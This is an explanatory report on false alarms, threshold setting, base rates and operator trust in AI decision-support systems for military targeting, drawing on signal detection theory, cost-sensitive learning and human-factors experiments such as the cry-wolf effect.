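# False alarms, operator trust and safety assurance in AI decision support for military targeting

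## AI alerts in military targeting and the ways they can be wrong

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations for a decision. Military targeting is the work of choosing people and objects to act against and deciding how to do so. In targeting, such a system might flag a radar track as suspicious or rank the vehicles in a video feed, but it does not release a weapon itself. Some of these systems raise alerts, and some makers set them to miss as few threats as possible, which leads to many alerts about harmless things. Whether this trade-off is sensible depends largely on how people respond to the alerts.

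Armed forces have used decision support tools for decades, including in air defence. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes the older ones as rule-based, meaning that the same input consistently yields the same output. Newer ones extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output. Commanders want them because they must take in a lot of information quickly and use it to make life-and-death decisions, according to an April 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang caution that the word "support" presumes the software helps the person who decides, when it sometimes seems to do the reverse.

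### From finding an object to striking it

An autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision, while a decision-support system informs one. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines autonomous weapons as those that, after activation, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A person may supervise such a weapon and may be able to override it, but the weapon can operate without that person.

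An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something prevents the attack, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from decision support indirect "in principle". The qualification matters because a person who approves whatever appears on the screen does very little to stop an error from causing harm. Some systems can operate in either role. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system does so independently. The same classification error would give the operator bad advice in manual mode and cause the system to launch a missile in auto-fire mode.

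Military doctrines divide the targeting process differently, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases: commanders set goals, staffs identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. In practice, the phases overlap and repeat. Decision support can be used in any phase, whereas autonomous weapons are used only during the mission. Blanchard and Bruun doubt, however, that decision support yet does much to help commanders set goals. When staffs draw up target lists, software can compare data about people's habits with data about known suspects and propose those who match. During the mission, it can help crews locate and track a target, and afterwards it can help estimate the damage.

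Dynamic targeting is the military term for attacking targets that appear too late to be included on a planned list. NATO's sequence for it is find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. An alert typically comes at the "find" step, and the later steps may follow within minutes, leaving little time to check whether the alert was right.

### Alert, nomination and identification

Three outputs of this process look alike on a screen and license very different actions.

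An **alert** is a software output indicating that an object may be a threat or a target. The software scores each object and raises an alert when the score passes a set value, called the threshold. An alert is a reason to check the object, but it does not establish what the object is.

A **nomination** is a proposal to put a person or object on a target list. Software or staff can make one, and more work follows before any attack. In the U.S. Army's *FM 6-20-10*, an older targeting manual, a headquarters cell collects the nominations, resolves duplicates, makes recommendations for review and produces a list in order of priority. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* describes a nomination list that feeds a shorter candidate list, whose entries still require vetting, validation or both. It also describes vetting as optional, so a later reader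 can't tell how thoroughly an entry was checked just because it is on a list. In a reservation to the 2021 edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine, the United States defines even a target as something "considered for possible engagement or other action".

An **identification** is the conclusion that an object is what somebody suspected, with as much confidence as the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may fire) require. Military texts often call it positive identification. It rarely comes from a single device. Crews combine plans, reports, surveillance and electronic signals, and the most informative evidence, such as a clear image, may be scarce or arrive late. When an image arrives late, the crew must work out whether it shows the object they are now tracking or a different one nearby. Allies do not agree on when identification happens. In the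 2016 edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9*, Italy recorded its view that identification falls within the mission phase only in dynamic targeting, where it happens at the "fix" step.

Confusing alerts, nominations and identifications is dangerous because people can lose track of the uncertainty at each handover. For example, an analyst might turn an alert into a nomination without looking further, and an officer might later read the nomination as an identification. The object would then be treated as a confirmed target, even though nobody had learned anything new about it since the alert.

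### Four outcomes

In a hypothetical example, software monitors aircraft near an airbase and raises an alert when a radar track may be an attack drone. Most of the other traffic is light civilian aircraft. Each track has four possible outcomes.

| | The system raises an alert | The system raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| **The track is an attack drone** | Hit: the crew has a reason to look and some time to act | Miss: the drone may reach the base unnoticed |
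| **The track is a light aircraft** | False alarm: the crew has to check, and should then stand down | Correct silence: the crew carries on with other work |

Researchers turn these outcomes into two rates. The hit rate is the share of real drones that trigger an alert, calculated as hits divided by hits plus misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless aircraft that trigger an alert, calculated as false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct silences. The share of alerts that are false is a different measure. It also depends on how rare drones are, so it can be very high even when the false alarm rate is low.

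The table classifies the software's alerts but not the crew's responses to them. A crew can do nothing after a hit, or shoot down a civilian aircraft after a false alarm.

### Why designers accept false alarms

For a given sensor and software, lowering the alert threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Risk-averse tuning means setting a low threshold to reduce misses, and it has a long history outside the military. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call it the fail-safe approach and find it in almost all safety-related workplaces. Designers there usually set thresholds so low that alarms sound at the slightest departure from normal, and most of these alarms are false.

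The reasoning is sound, though limited. A missed fire can kill everyone in a building, while a false alarm sends them outside for a few minutes. When one kind of error is so much worse than the other, it makes sense to accept many of the minor errors to avoid one serious one.

In targeting, though, a false alarm does little harm only if somebody checks the alert before anybody fires. Checking takes some attention and may cause a delay, but an unchecked false alarm can lead to the deaths of people in a light aircraft, for example. A low alert threshold therefore assumes that people will check the alerts, and testing the software alone cannot show whether they will.

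Users can also change the threshold the manufacturer set. CSET recommends that commanders decide when and where forces may use such a system, and that they prepare those forces to adapt its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. An alert that looks the same on the display may then be much weaker evidence on one day than on another.

### Two directions of caution

"Cautious" can describe two opposite settings. A cautious threat-alerting system hardly ever misses a threat, and its designers accept some alerts about harmless objects. A protective system looks for what nobody may attack, such as hospitals, ambulances and people who are surrendering. If it is cautious, it hardly ever misses one of these, and its designers accept that it will mark some lawful targets as protected. A more cautious threat-alerting system is therefore more likely to label a harmless person a possible target,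 while more caution in a protective system makes it more likely to help spare him.

Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, argue for protective alerts. They distinguish "MaxAI", which could judge when lethal action is obligatory, from "MinAI", which deals only with what is impermissible. They prefer to start with MinAI because its task is narrower. Standard image recognition could identify a red cross on a tent, but it could not weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Their examples include a detector that marks red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital, and trial images in which a classifier picks out a person with a white flag. These examples show that recognition is feasible, but not how often it would fail in smoke, at night or when an enemy is trying to defeat it.

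They base their case on human error, and report an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties. The vast majority happened because people missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. In 2015, American forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, although the hospital had reported its location and was on the no-strike list of places and people that a force has marked as off limits. The attack was a case of dynamic targeting, in defence of troops on the ground, and short notice makes it harder to consult such a list.

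Devitt and her co-authors describe what happens when an operator and a protective machine each assess an object and either can stop the attack. The table below rearranges their eight cases.

| Operator's judgement | Machine's judgement | If the object is protected | If the object is not protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protection holds | False protection: the attack does not happen |
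| Protected | Not protected | Protection holds, because the operator stops the attack | False protection, because the operator stops the attack |
| Not protected | Protected | Protection holds, because the machine stops the attack | False protection, because the machine stops the attack |
| Not protected | Not protected | Protection fails | The attack goes ahead within the law |

An attack goes ahead only when the operator and the machine both judge the object unprotected. A protected hospital is therefore attacked only if both misjudge it, which is why Devitt and colleagues describe the machine as a safety net. How much protection the machine adds depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the operator's, which the table cannot show. Devitt and colleagues also note that a coloured emblem may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor. A classifier working from the same infrared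 image would probably miss it too.

The right-hand column shows the military disadvantage. Devitt and colleagues write that false protection by natural error should be infrequent, and they suggest new legal restrictions for cases where an enemy deliberately causes it. But a protective system with a low threshold will produce more false protection, for the same reason that a threat-alerting system with a low threshold produces more false alarms. This error can cause harm. If the object is a rocket launcher that is firing on troops, those troops remain under fire because the launcher was not attacked.

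Counting errors about protected entities also requires a definition of "protected". NATO's no-strike list contains entities that the alliance's governing council has designated as protected. Germany noted in the 2016 doctrine that an entity may be listed for reasons of policy as well as law, so attacking a listed entity does not always violate the law.

### Trust, compliance, reliance, misuse and disuse

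Whether an operator checks an alert depends partly on trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from behaviour, since an operator may trust a system but not use it because they lack time or using it is too much trouble. Another common definition treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, combines the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. So an operator might accept an alert about a supply truck but reject one about a passenger aircraft, even with the same attitude towards the software in both cases.

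People's behaviour towards an alerting system has two parts. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance is treating the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. The psychologist Joachim Meyer suggested this distinction after an experiment he reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) then developed it into a general account of how people respond to warnings. Many other writers, including Lee and See, use "reliance" for any dependence on automation, so the word needs to be read with care.

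Wiczorek and Meyer show how to measure compliance and reliance. Students sorted good products from faulty ones, first alone and then with a red or green cue from an imperfect aid. The researchers used each student's hit rate and false alarm rate to calculate a cut-off, *c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)], where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A student with a low *c* needs little evidence before calling a product faulty. Compliance is how far *c* falls under a red cue, and reliance is how far it rises under a green one. If a student has a cut-off of 0 when working alone, −0.8 under red cues and 0.3 under green, then compliance is 0.8 and reliance is 0.3, so red cues shift this student's cut-off much more than green ones do.

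To call an operator's behaviour misuse or disuse is to judge that it does not suit the system. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking the evidence oneself, can lead to misuse. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. They write that the people who set the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections have often not considered the base rate, meaning how rarely the condition occurs. They also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without properly considering how this affects human performance, and leave the operator with whatever work remains.

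An operator at the airbase who passes alerts to a missile crew as if they were identifications is misusing the system. One who mutes it after a morning of false alarms from light aircraft is disusing it, if it would have helped. When the threshold is low and the sensor is capable, silence is good evidence that no drone is near, but a single alert is weak evidence that one is. The operator does best to rely on the silence and check each alert.

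## How avoiding missed threats produces false alarms

Signal detection theory explains why a detector that misses fewer threats also raises more false alarms. Radar researchers developed much of it in the early 1950s, and psychologists soon applied it to human observers. With a few assumptions, it also shows how many more false alarms come with each extra detection, and how harmful a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, to justify a chosen threshold.

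### Overlapping scores

The software at the airbase might calculate each track's score from its speed, height and radar reflection. Attack drones tend to score higher than light aircraft, but the two sets of scores overlap because some light aircraft fly like drones and some drones look like light aircraft on radar. The simplest version of the theory treats the two sets as normal curves of the same width. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses this version to model people who work with alert systems. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the detector cannot tell drones from light aircraft.

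The threshold is a line across both curves. The share of the drone curve above the line is the hit rate, and the share of the aircraft curve above it is the false alarm rate. Lowering the line raises both rates. This is why an observer cannot reduce misses without increasing false alarms, as Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*.

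Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from a corner where the system never raises an alert to the opposite corner where it always does. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, while a better sensor or model raises the curve. Testers can tell these changes apart by calculating d′. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the formula as d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If both rates rise while d′ stays the same, only the threshold has changed.

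### Ten thousand tracks

Suppose the airbase software examines 10,000 tracks, of which 100 are attack drones and 9,900 are light aircraft, and that d′ is 2. If the aircraft scores are centred on 0, the drone scores are centred on 2, and a neutral threshold lies halfway, at 1. About 84% of drones score above the threshold, giving 84 hits, but so do about 16% of aircraft, giving 1,570 false alarms. The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is therefore 84 out of some 1,650, or 5%.

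A commander who wants to catch 95 of the 100 drones has to lower the threshold to 0.355, because 95% of the area under a normal curve lies above a point 1.645 standard deviations below its centre. About 36% of the aircraft also score above 0.355. The table compares this setting and two others with the neutral one.

| Setting | Drones caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 aircraft | Share of alerts that are correct |
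|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, neutral threshold | 84 | about 1,570 | 5% |
| d′ = 2, threshold set to catch 95% | 95 | about 3,580 | 2.6% |
| d′ = 2, threshold set to catch 99% | 99 | about 6,200 | 1.6% |
| d′ = 4, threshold set to catch 95% | 95 | about 92 | 51% |

Each further drone detected adds more false alarms than the last. Going from 84 hits to 95 adds about 185 false alarms per extra drone, and going from 95 to 99 adds about 660. This happens because the threshold is moving into the tail of the drone curve, where few drones remain to be found, while still crossing the part of the aircraft curve where many aircraft lie.

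Raising d′ from 2 to 4 lets the system catch the same 95 drones with 92 false alarms instead of 3,580. Changing the threshold at d′ = 2 could not achieve this. Raising d′ requires better information, such as from a second sensor that detects something the radar cannot, or a model that makes better use of the existing data.

### Why rare threats make most alerts wrong

The neutral setting at d′ = 2 classifies 84% of drones and 84% of aircraft correctly, yet 95% of its alerts are false. The reason is the base rate, the share of all examined objects that really are threats. If *p* is the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, then

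positive predictive value = *pH* ÷ [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*].

The example has 99 aircraft for every drone, so even a small false alarm rate *F* produces many false alarms. *F* would have to be about 1% for half the alerts to be correct.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this problem with a hypothetical security screening of 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious security violators. The polygraph test in the example is more accurate than the council thought realistic (d′ of about 1.8). With the threshold set to catch most violators, the test flags 16 of the 20, along with about 1,600 innocent employees. The report also applies a less accurate test, with a threshold that catches half the offenders, to two populations. Among criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81% of those flagged are guilty. Among employees, one in 1,000 of whom is deceptive,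 0.4% of those flagged are deceptive.

In these calculations, the base rate mattered far more than the threshold or the test's accuracy. There were about 1,000 times as many false positives per correct detection at a base rate of one in 1,000 as at one in two. An appendix from the National Academies Press shows that raising the test's accuracy from a d′ of about 1.2 to an unrealistically high 1.8 cut false positives per correct detection only to about a third of their earlier number. The National Research Council warned readers not to take its exact figures literally, because it had chosen equal-width normal curves for simplicity, but it expected the orders of magnitude to hold for any plausible curves. The same caution applies to the figures for the 10,000 tracks.

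A test on a balanced set of images can therefore make a targeting system's alerts look far more reliable than they will be in use. If half the test images show threats, 72% of alerts are correct at the 95% setting with d′ = 2. If only one object in 100 is a threat, 2.6% of alerts are correct at the same setting. Threats are even rarer in many military situations. In Iraq in 2003, for example, friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered the missiles that air-defence crews were looking for.

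### The costs a threshold implies

Whether 3,580 false alarms are too many depends on how bad they are compared with misses. Consider all the tracks that have one particular score, *x*. Raising an alert on them avoids misses in proportion to the number of drones among them, and causes false alarms in proportion to the number of aircraft. The alerts are worth raising as long as the harm they avoid is at least as great as the harm they cause. The best threshold is therefore the score at which the two balance:

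Suppose a decision aid scores each radar track and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold *x*. One curve shows the distribution of scores for hostile drones, another shows it for aircraft that pose no threat, and *p* is the proportion of tracks that are drones. If higher scores are relatively more likely to come from drones, the threshold that minimizes the expected cost of errors satisfies (height of drone curve at *x*) ÷ (height of aircraft curve at *x*) = [(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss], where cost means the harm assigned to each error. Assigning more harm to a miss reduces the right side of the equation and so lowers the threshold. The system then misses fewer drones but raises more false alarms about aircraft.

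The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the score is of drones than of aircraft. Douer and Meyer give a more general form with separate values for all four outcomes. Here, each error's cost is the difference in value between making the error and getting the same case right.

Anyone who knows the threshold and the base rate can also use the formula in reverse, to calculate how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm for that threshold to be the best choice. At the 95% setting with d′ = 2, the likelihood ratio is *e*^(2 × 0.355 − 2), or about 0.275. There are 99 aircraft per drone, so this setting is best only if a miss is about 99 ÷ 0.275 = 360 times as bad as a false alarm. For the 99% setting, the ratio is about 1,400.

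Even the "neutral" threshold treats a missed drone as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, because it ignores how rare drones are. Some common statistical methods ignore this too. *Decision curve analysis revisited* contrasts thresholds based on a user's own view of how bad each error is with thresholds that maximise a statistic such as the Youden index, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. In the drone example, maximising the Youden index gives the neutral threshold whatever the base rate, so an engineer who uses it has accepted the 99-to-1 ratio, perhaps without noticing. If the two errors were equally bad, the best threshold would catch only about 10 of the 100 drones, with about 5 false alarms.

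The implied ratio also depends on the quality of the sensor. At d′ = 4, catching 95% of drones implies that a miss is only about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. A requirement to "detect 95% of threats" is therefore weak evidence of how the people who set it weighed the two errors. They may never have weighed them, in which case they accepted the ratio without intending it.

Engineers often express the threshold as a probability instead. As Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows, when correct decisions cost nothing, the system should raise an alert once the probability of a threat exceeds

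cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

With a ratio of 360, the weakest alerts have a 1 in 361 (0.28%) chance of being correct, about a tenth of the 2.6% average for all alerts at this setting. A display that shows every alert in the same red hides this difference.

### When a false alarm costs more than a second look

Alerting on something that is 99.7% likely to be harmless can be rational. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Similarly, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers probability thresholds between 5% and 30% for sending a sample to an expert or for further tissue tests. A 5% threshold treats a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. That ratio is much lower than 360 to 1, but in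 both cases the argument for a low threshold is that a false alarm leads to another examination.

If a crew member needs one minute to check a track, a ratio of 360 means accepting up to six hours of checking to catch one more drone. If that drone might kill several people, the six hours are worthwhile, and an even lower threshold could be justified. The practical obstacle is the total workload, because checking about 3,670 alerts at a minute each takes 61 hours, and a drone may arrive in minutes.

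The calculation changes if a false alarm can lead to a strike. Suppose that shooting down a civilian aircraft is as bad as missing a drone. The average harm from a false alarm is then the harm from checking it, plus the harm from a miss multiplied by the chance that the crew fires anyway. For a miss to remain at least 360 times as bad as a false alarm, the crew must fire on no more than one false alarm in 360, even if checking does no harm. At that rate, the 3,580 false alarms would still lead the crew to shoot down about ten harmless aircraft.

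Somewhat less careful checking changes the best threshold considerably. If the crew fires on one false alarm in 100, the ratio cannot exceed 100, and the best threshold is roughly the neutral one. If it fires on one in ten, the best threshold catches only about 44 of the 100 drones. These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the crew responds correctly to every real drone, and human mistakes on real threats would complicate the calculation. Still, nobody can justify the 95% setting without knowing how often the crew fires on false alarms.

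*The Human Factor in AI Safety* (Saberi, 2022) compares two hypothetical users who follow software blindly. One uses a scam email filter and is safer if it flags too many emails, because losing a genuine email usually matters less than trusting a fraudulent one. The other uses a system that recommends films for her child and is safer if it recommends too few. These simple examples have no data behind them, but the distinction is useful. A targeting alert that a crew acts on without checking resembles the film recommendation, because the harm comes from following a wrong one.

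The harm an error does also varies from one object to another. A false alarm over open sea may waste a minute, while one in an airline corridor may endanger hundreds of passengers. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that when the harm differs between cases, each case can have its own threshold. Lynn and colleagues show that the best threshold for the average harm can differ from the average of the best thresholds. A single threshold for a whole region may therefore suit neither the sea nor the corridor.

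### How engineers tune machine-learning systems

The most direct method is to train a model to estimate probabilities and then choose a **score cut-off**. An engineer can calculate the cut-off from the cost formula, or try many cut-offs on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training) and pick the one with the lowest total cost. Trying many cut-offs helps when the model ranks objects well but gives inaccurate probabilities. Elkan reports that this is typical of naive Bayes classifiers, whose estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1.

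A classifier whose cut-off meets a target miss rate in a sample can still exceed that rate in use. *THORS* (2018) warns that classifiers whose makers directly cap the miss rate in a sample are likely to have a much larger miss rate afterwards. The problem is worse when threats are rare. If the validation data contain 100 threats and the target is a 5% miss rate, the cut-off depends on the few lowest-scoring threats, so a different sample of 100 could give a different cut-off.

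Engineers can use **class weights** to make each missed threat count more heavily during training, so the model learns to produce more alerts. This can be a single setting in ordinary software. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package, shows users how to calculate a weight from a table of costs. In its example about bank loans, the weight for the positive class is 5. Because the theoretical weight may not suit the problem, the tutorial also shows how to search for a better one by trial.

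Engineers can get a similar effect by changing the **training mix**, either duplicating examples of threats or discarding examples of harmless objects. Under Elkan's formula, if a missed threat counts as 360 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers should keep one harmless example in 360 for a model that normally uses a 50% threshold. That would leave about 28 of the 9,900 aircraft in the drone example, far too few to represent the variety of civilian traffic. Giving each aircraft a weight of 1/360 instead keeps all the data. But Elkan argued that changing the mix has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommended training on the data as they are and applying the ratio afterwards.

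More recent evidence from neural networks supports that advice. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays and everyday photographs. In one version, they counted errors on a chosen class 99 times as much during training. In the other, they trained without weights and then adjusted the predictions to reflect the same 99-to-1 preference. They ran each version five times. For pneumonia, the average weighted error score was about 7% lower with the later adjustment (0.749) than with weights in training (0.805). The later adjustment had a better average score in every task they tried. Its advantage was smaller for the final classifications, and disappeared for two of the four lung and heart conditions.

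They attribute this to the heavy weight pushing almost every prediction towards "pneumonia", which leaves the model little to gain from learning to tell the cases apart. An engineer who uses weights only to move the threshold may therefore end up with a model that is worse at telling cases apart. The result may not hold for surveillance video or for every model, but it gives developers of targeting systems a good reason to compare the two methods before relying on weights.

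Other systems have no fixed cut-off and instead show staff a **ranked list**, usually only as long as the number of objects they can examine. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) treats this kind of limit as a constraint on the threshold. If the airbase crew can check 200 of the 10,000 tracks at d′ = 2, the top 200 will contain about 44 drones and 156 aircraft. Nobody will check the other 56 drones, which rank lower. Stopping at 200 implies that a miss is only about 10 times as bad as a false alarm, however cautious the model is and however much the commander fears a miss.

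### When the base rate changes

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often objects turn out to be threats. For example, about 30% of the objects it scores at 30% should be threats. Calibration holds only for a particular mix of threats and harmless objects. If engineers train a model on equal numbers of drones and aircraft, its scores may be accurate for that mix and badly wrong at the airbase.

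When nothing but the base rate has changed, there is a simple correction. It uses odds, the probability of a threat divided by the probability of no threat:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds).

A score of 90% from a model trained on the balanced data means odds of 9 to 1. At the airbase the base-rate odds are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. The same correction reduces a score of 99% to 50%. An operator who reads the uncorrected score would greatly overestimate the danger.

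The base rate can also shift during an operation. If the number of drones falls from 100 to 10 per 10,000 tracks while the threshold stays at the 95% setting, the crew will see about 3,620 alerts instead of 3,670. They will barely notice the difference, but the share of alerts that are correct will fall from 2.6% to 0.26%. Keeping the same threshold then means treating a miss as about 3,600 times as bad as a false alarm. A ranked list has the same weakness, because its top 200 tracks would contain about 5 drones instead of 44 and the list would look just as long.

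Correcting for the shift requires knowing the new base rate, which is seldom possible in wartime. Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, observe that a wrong belief about the base rate leads to more wrongful accusations, especially when designers regard trusting the wrong person as very costly. They write about software that decides on loans and welfare payments, but one error they describe would also apply to targeting. If developers already believe that fraud is widespread, a large number of flagged people looks like proof that the system works. A headquarters that expects many infiltrators could misread a large number of alerts in the same way.

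Elkan's correction also assumes that threats and harmless objects each look the same as before. This assumption fails if an enemy switches to a different drone, or if large numbers of refugees move onto roads that used to carry mainly military traffic. The curves then move, d′ may fall, and adjusting for the base rate will not restore the old performance. Staff need labelled examples from the new conditions to find out how the system now performs.

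### Language models without an explicit threshold

Staff might also use a language model, software that generates text, to read surveillance reports and list possible threats. Such a tool may have no score and no set cut-off. But it either lists each object in the reports or leaves it out, so it has a hit rate and a false alarm rate like any other detector. It also has a response bias, a tendency towards "threat" or "no threat" that is separate from its skill at telling threats from other objects.

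Both instructions and training can shift that bias. An instruction to list "anything that could be hostile" will probably produce more alerts than one to list "vehicles with clear signs of hostile intent". A request for the ten most suspicious vehicles works like a ranked list, and is likely to return ten even when none is a threat. Developers can also shift the bias in training by penalising omissions more heavily than unnecessary warnings.

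Testers can measure the effect by running the same labelled reports through the tool under different instructions. Suppose the first instruction gives a 95% hit rate and a 36% false alarm rate, and the second gives 84% and 16%. Both pairs correspond to a d′ of about 2, so the wording has changed the tool's bias but not its discrimination. If an updated model then gave 95% and 16%, d′ would be about 2.6, which would show that discrimination had improved.

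People can change the balance between missed threats and false alarms in a tool that uses a language model without realising it. An analyst who rewrites a prompt to get shorter summaries may raise the miss rate, and so may a software update. Asking the model for a confidence percentage for each object does not solve this problem, because that figure is also generated text and may be badly calibrated. Developers can set a cut-off on the percentage, but only after checking the figures against labelled cases from the setting where staff will use the tool. They would have to repeat the check whenever the prompt or the model changes.

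## Why operators stop responding to frequent false alarms

At the 95% setting, the airbase crew would receive about 3,670 alerts, and 95 of them would be correct. People who work with alarms like these often respond more slowly as the false ones accumulate, and some stop responding. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, the subject of Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984). This loss of compliance defeats the purpose of a low threshold, because a crew that ignores a true alert still misses the drone.

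### What operators learn from false alarms

One explanation is that operators learn how often an alarm is right. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out that operators seldom know a system's hit rate or false alarm rate, but experience can give them a rough idea of its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. The paper describes a 1995 laboratory experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people still mostly answered at once when as few as 39% of the alarms were correct, but became clearly slower when only 25% were.

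An operator who ignores an alarm may be making a reasonable decision. Elkan's cost formula applies to people as well as to software. If a needless response and a missed event are equally bad, and the operator has no way to check an alarm, the operator should ignore every alarm once fewer than half are correct. Designers who chose a low threshold wanted to avoid missing a drone. The operator also has other work, such as answering the radio, and may consider each interruption more harmful than the designers did.

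Many people respond to roughly the same share of alarms as they believe to be correct, which psychologists call probability matching. Manzey and colleagues report that most participants did this in a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, where 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were correct. Only about 10% of participants answered every alarm or none. When most alarms are correct, matching is less accurate than following every alarm. If 80% of alarms are correct and an operator follows a random 80% of them, the operator is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% for following them all.

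When threats are rare, matching can cancel out the benefit of a low threshold. At the neutral setting in the drone example, the software detects 84 drones and 5% of its alerts are correct. A crew that acted on a random 5% of alerts would respond to about four drones. At the 95% setting, the software detects 95 drones but only 2.6% of its alerts are correct, so a crew that acted on a random 2.6% of alerts would respond to only two or three drones. No real crew would choose its alerts at random, but the example shows how a more sensitive detector could leave a base less well defended.

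False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. A false alarm interrupts the operator, who often discovers the error immediately, whereas a miss may go unnoticed for some time or for good. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) suggests that this could lead operators to regard a system as generally prone to error, without distinguishing false alarms from misses.

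Under any of these explanations, an operator may stop responding without reporting distrust. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016), a review led by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, found that some people report high trust and still work manually, while others report low trust and follow a poor system anyway, particularly when they are busy. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a weak substitute for recording which alerts a crew answered and how quickly.

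### Whether false alarms also make operators doubt silence

If operators responded sensibly to each kind of error, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance. Operators can fully trust the silence of a system that never misses, however many false alarms it raises. Much of the value of a low threshold depends on that trust, because it lets the crew get on with other work.

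Dixon and colleagues tested the idea on 32 students, divided into four groups. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The main session had 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right in 60% of trials but made opposite kinds of error. The researchers told the students which kind to expect.

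| Aid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Mean response time after a correct alarm | Students' d′ in detecting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (comparable trials) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. They still responded to the aid, agreeing with 93% of its correct alarms, but they took about four times as long as the students with the perfect aid, probably because they were double-checking the gauge. Even with the extra time, they wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

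The same students also did worse at the joystick task before any alarm had sounded. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until then, but they seem to have kept looking at it. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms harm both compliance and reliance, while misses harm only reliance. The evidence that misses harm only reliance is weaker than this suggests, because joystick performance did not differ significantly between the two imperfect aids and each group had only eight students (seven in the miss-prone group, after the researchers excluded one).

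Eye tracking provides some support. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had people fly a simulated drone with similar 60%-reliable aids. Frequent false alarms drew participants' gaze towards the instruments the aid was monitoring and away from their other tasks, although Dixon and colleagues considered the experiment too small for strong claims.

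The reason for this is less clear. The sounds may be distracting, or people may generalise from the false alarms they notice. Dixon and colleagues also suggest that operators may glance at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alarm faster. An operator who does this might trust the silence completely and still lose the free time it should provide.

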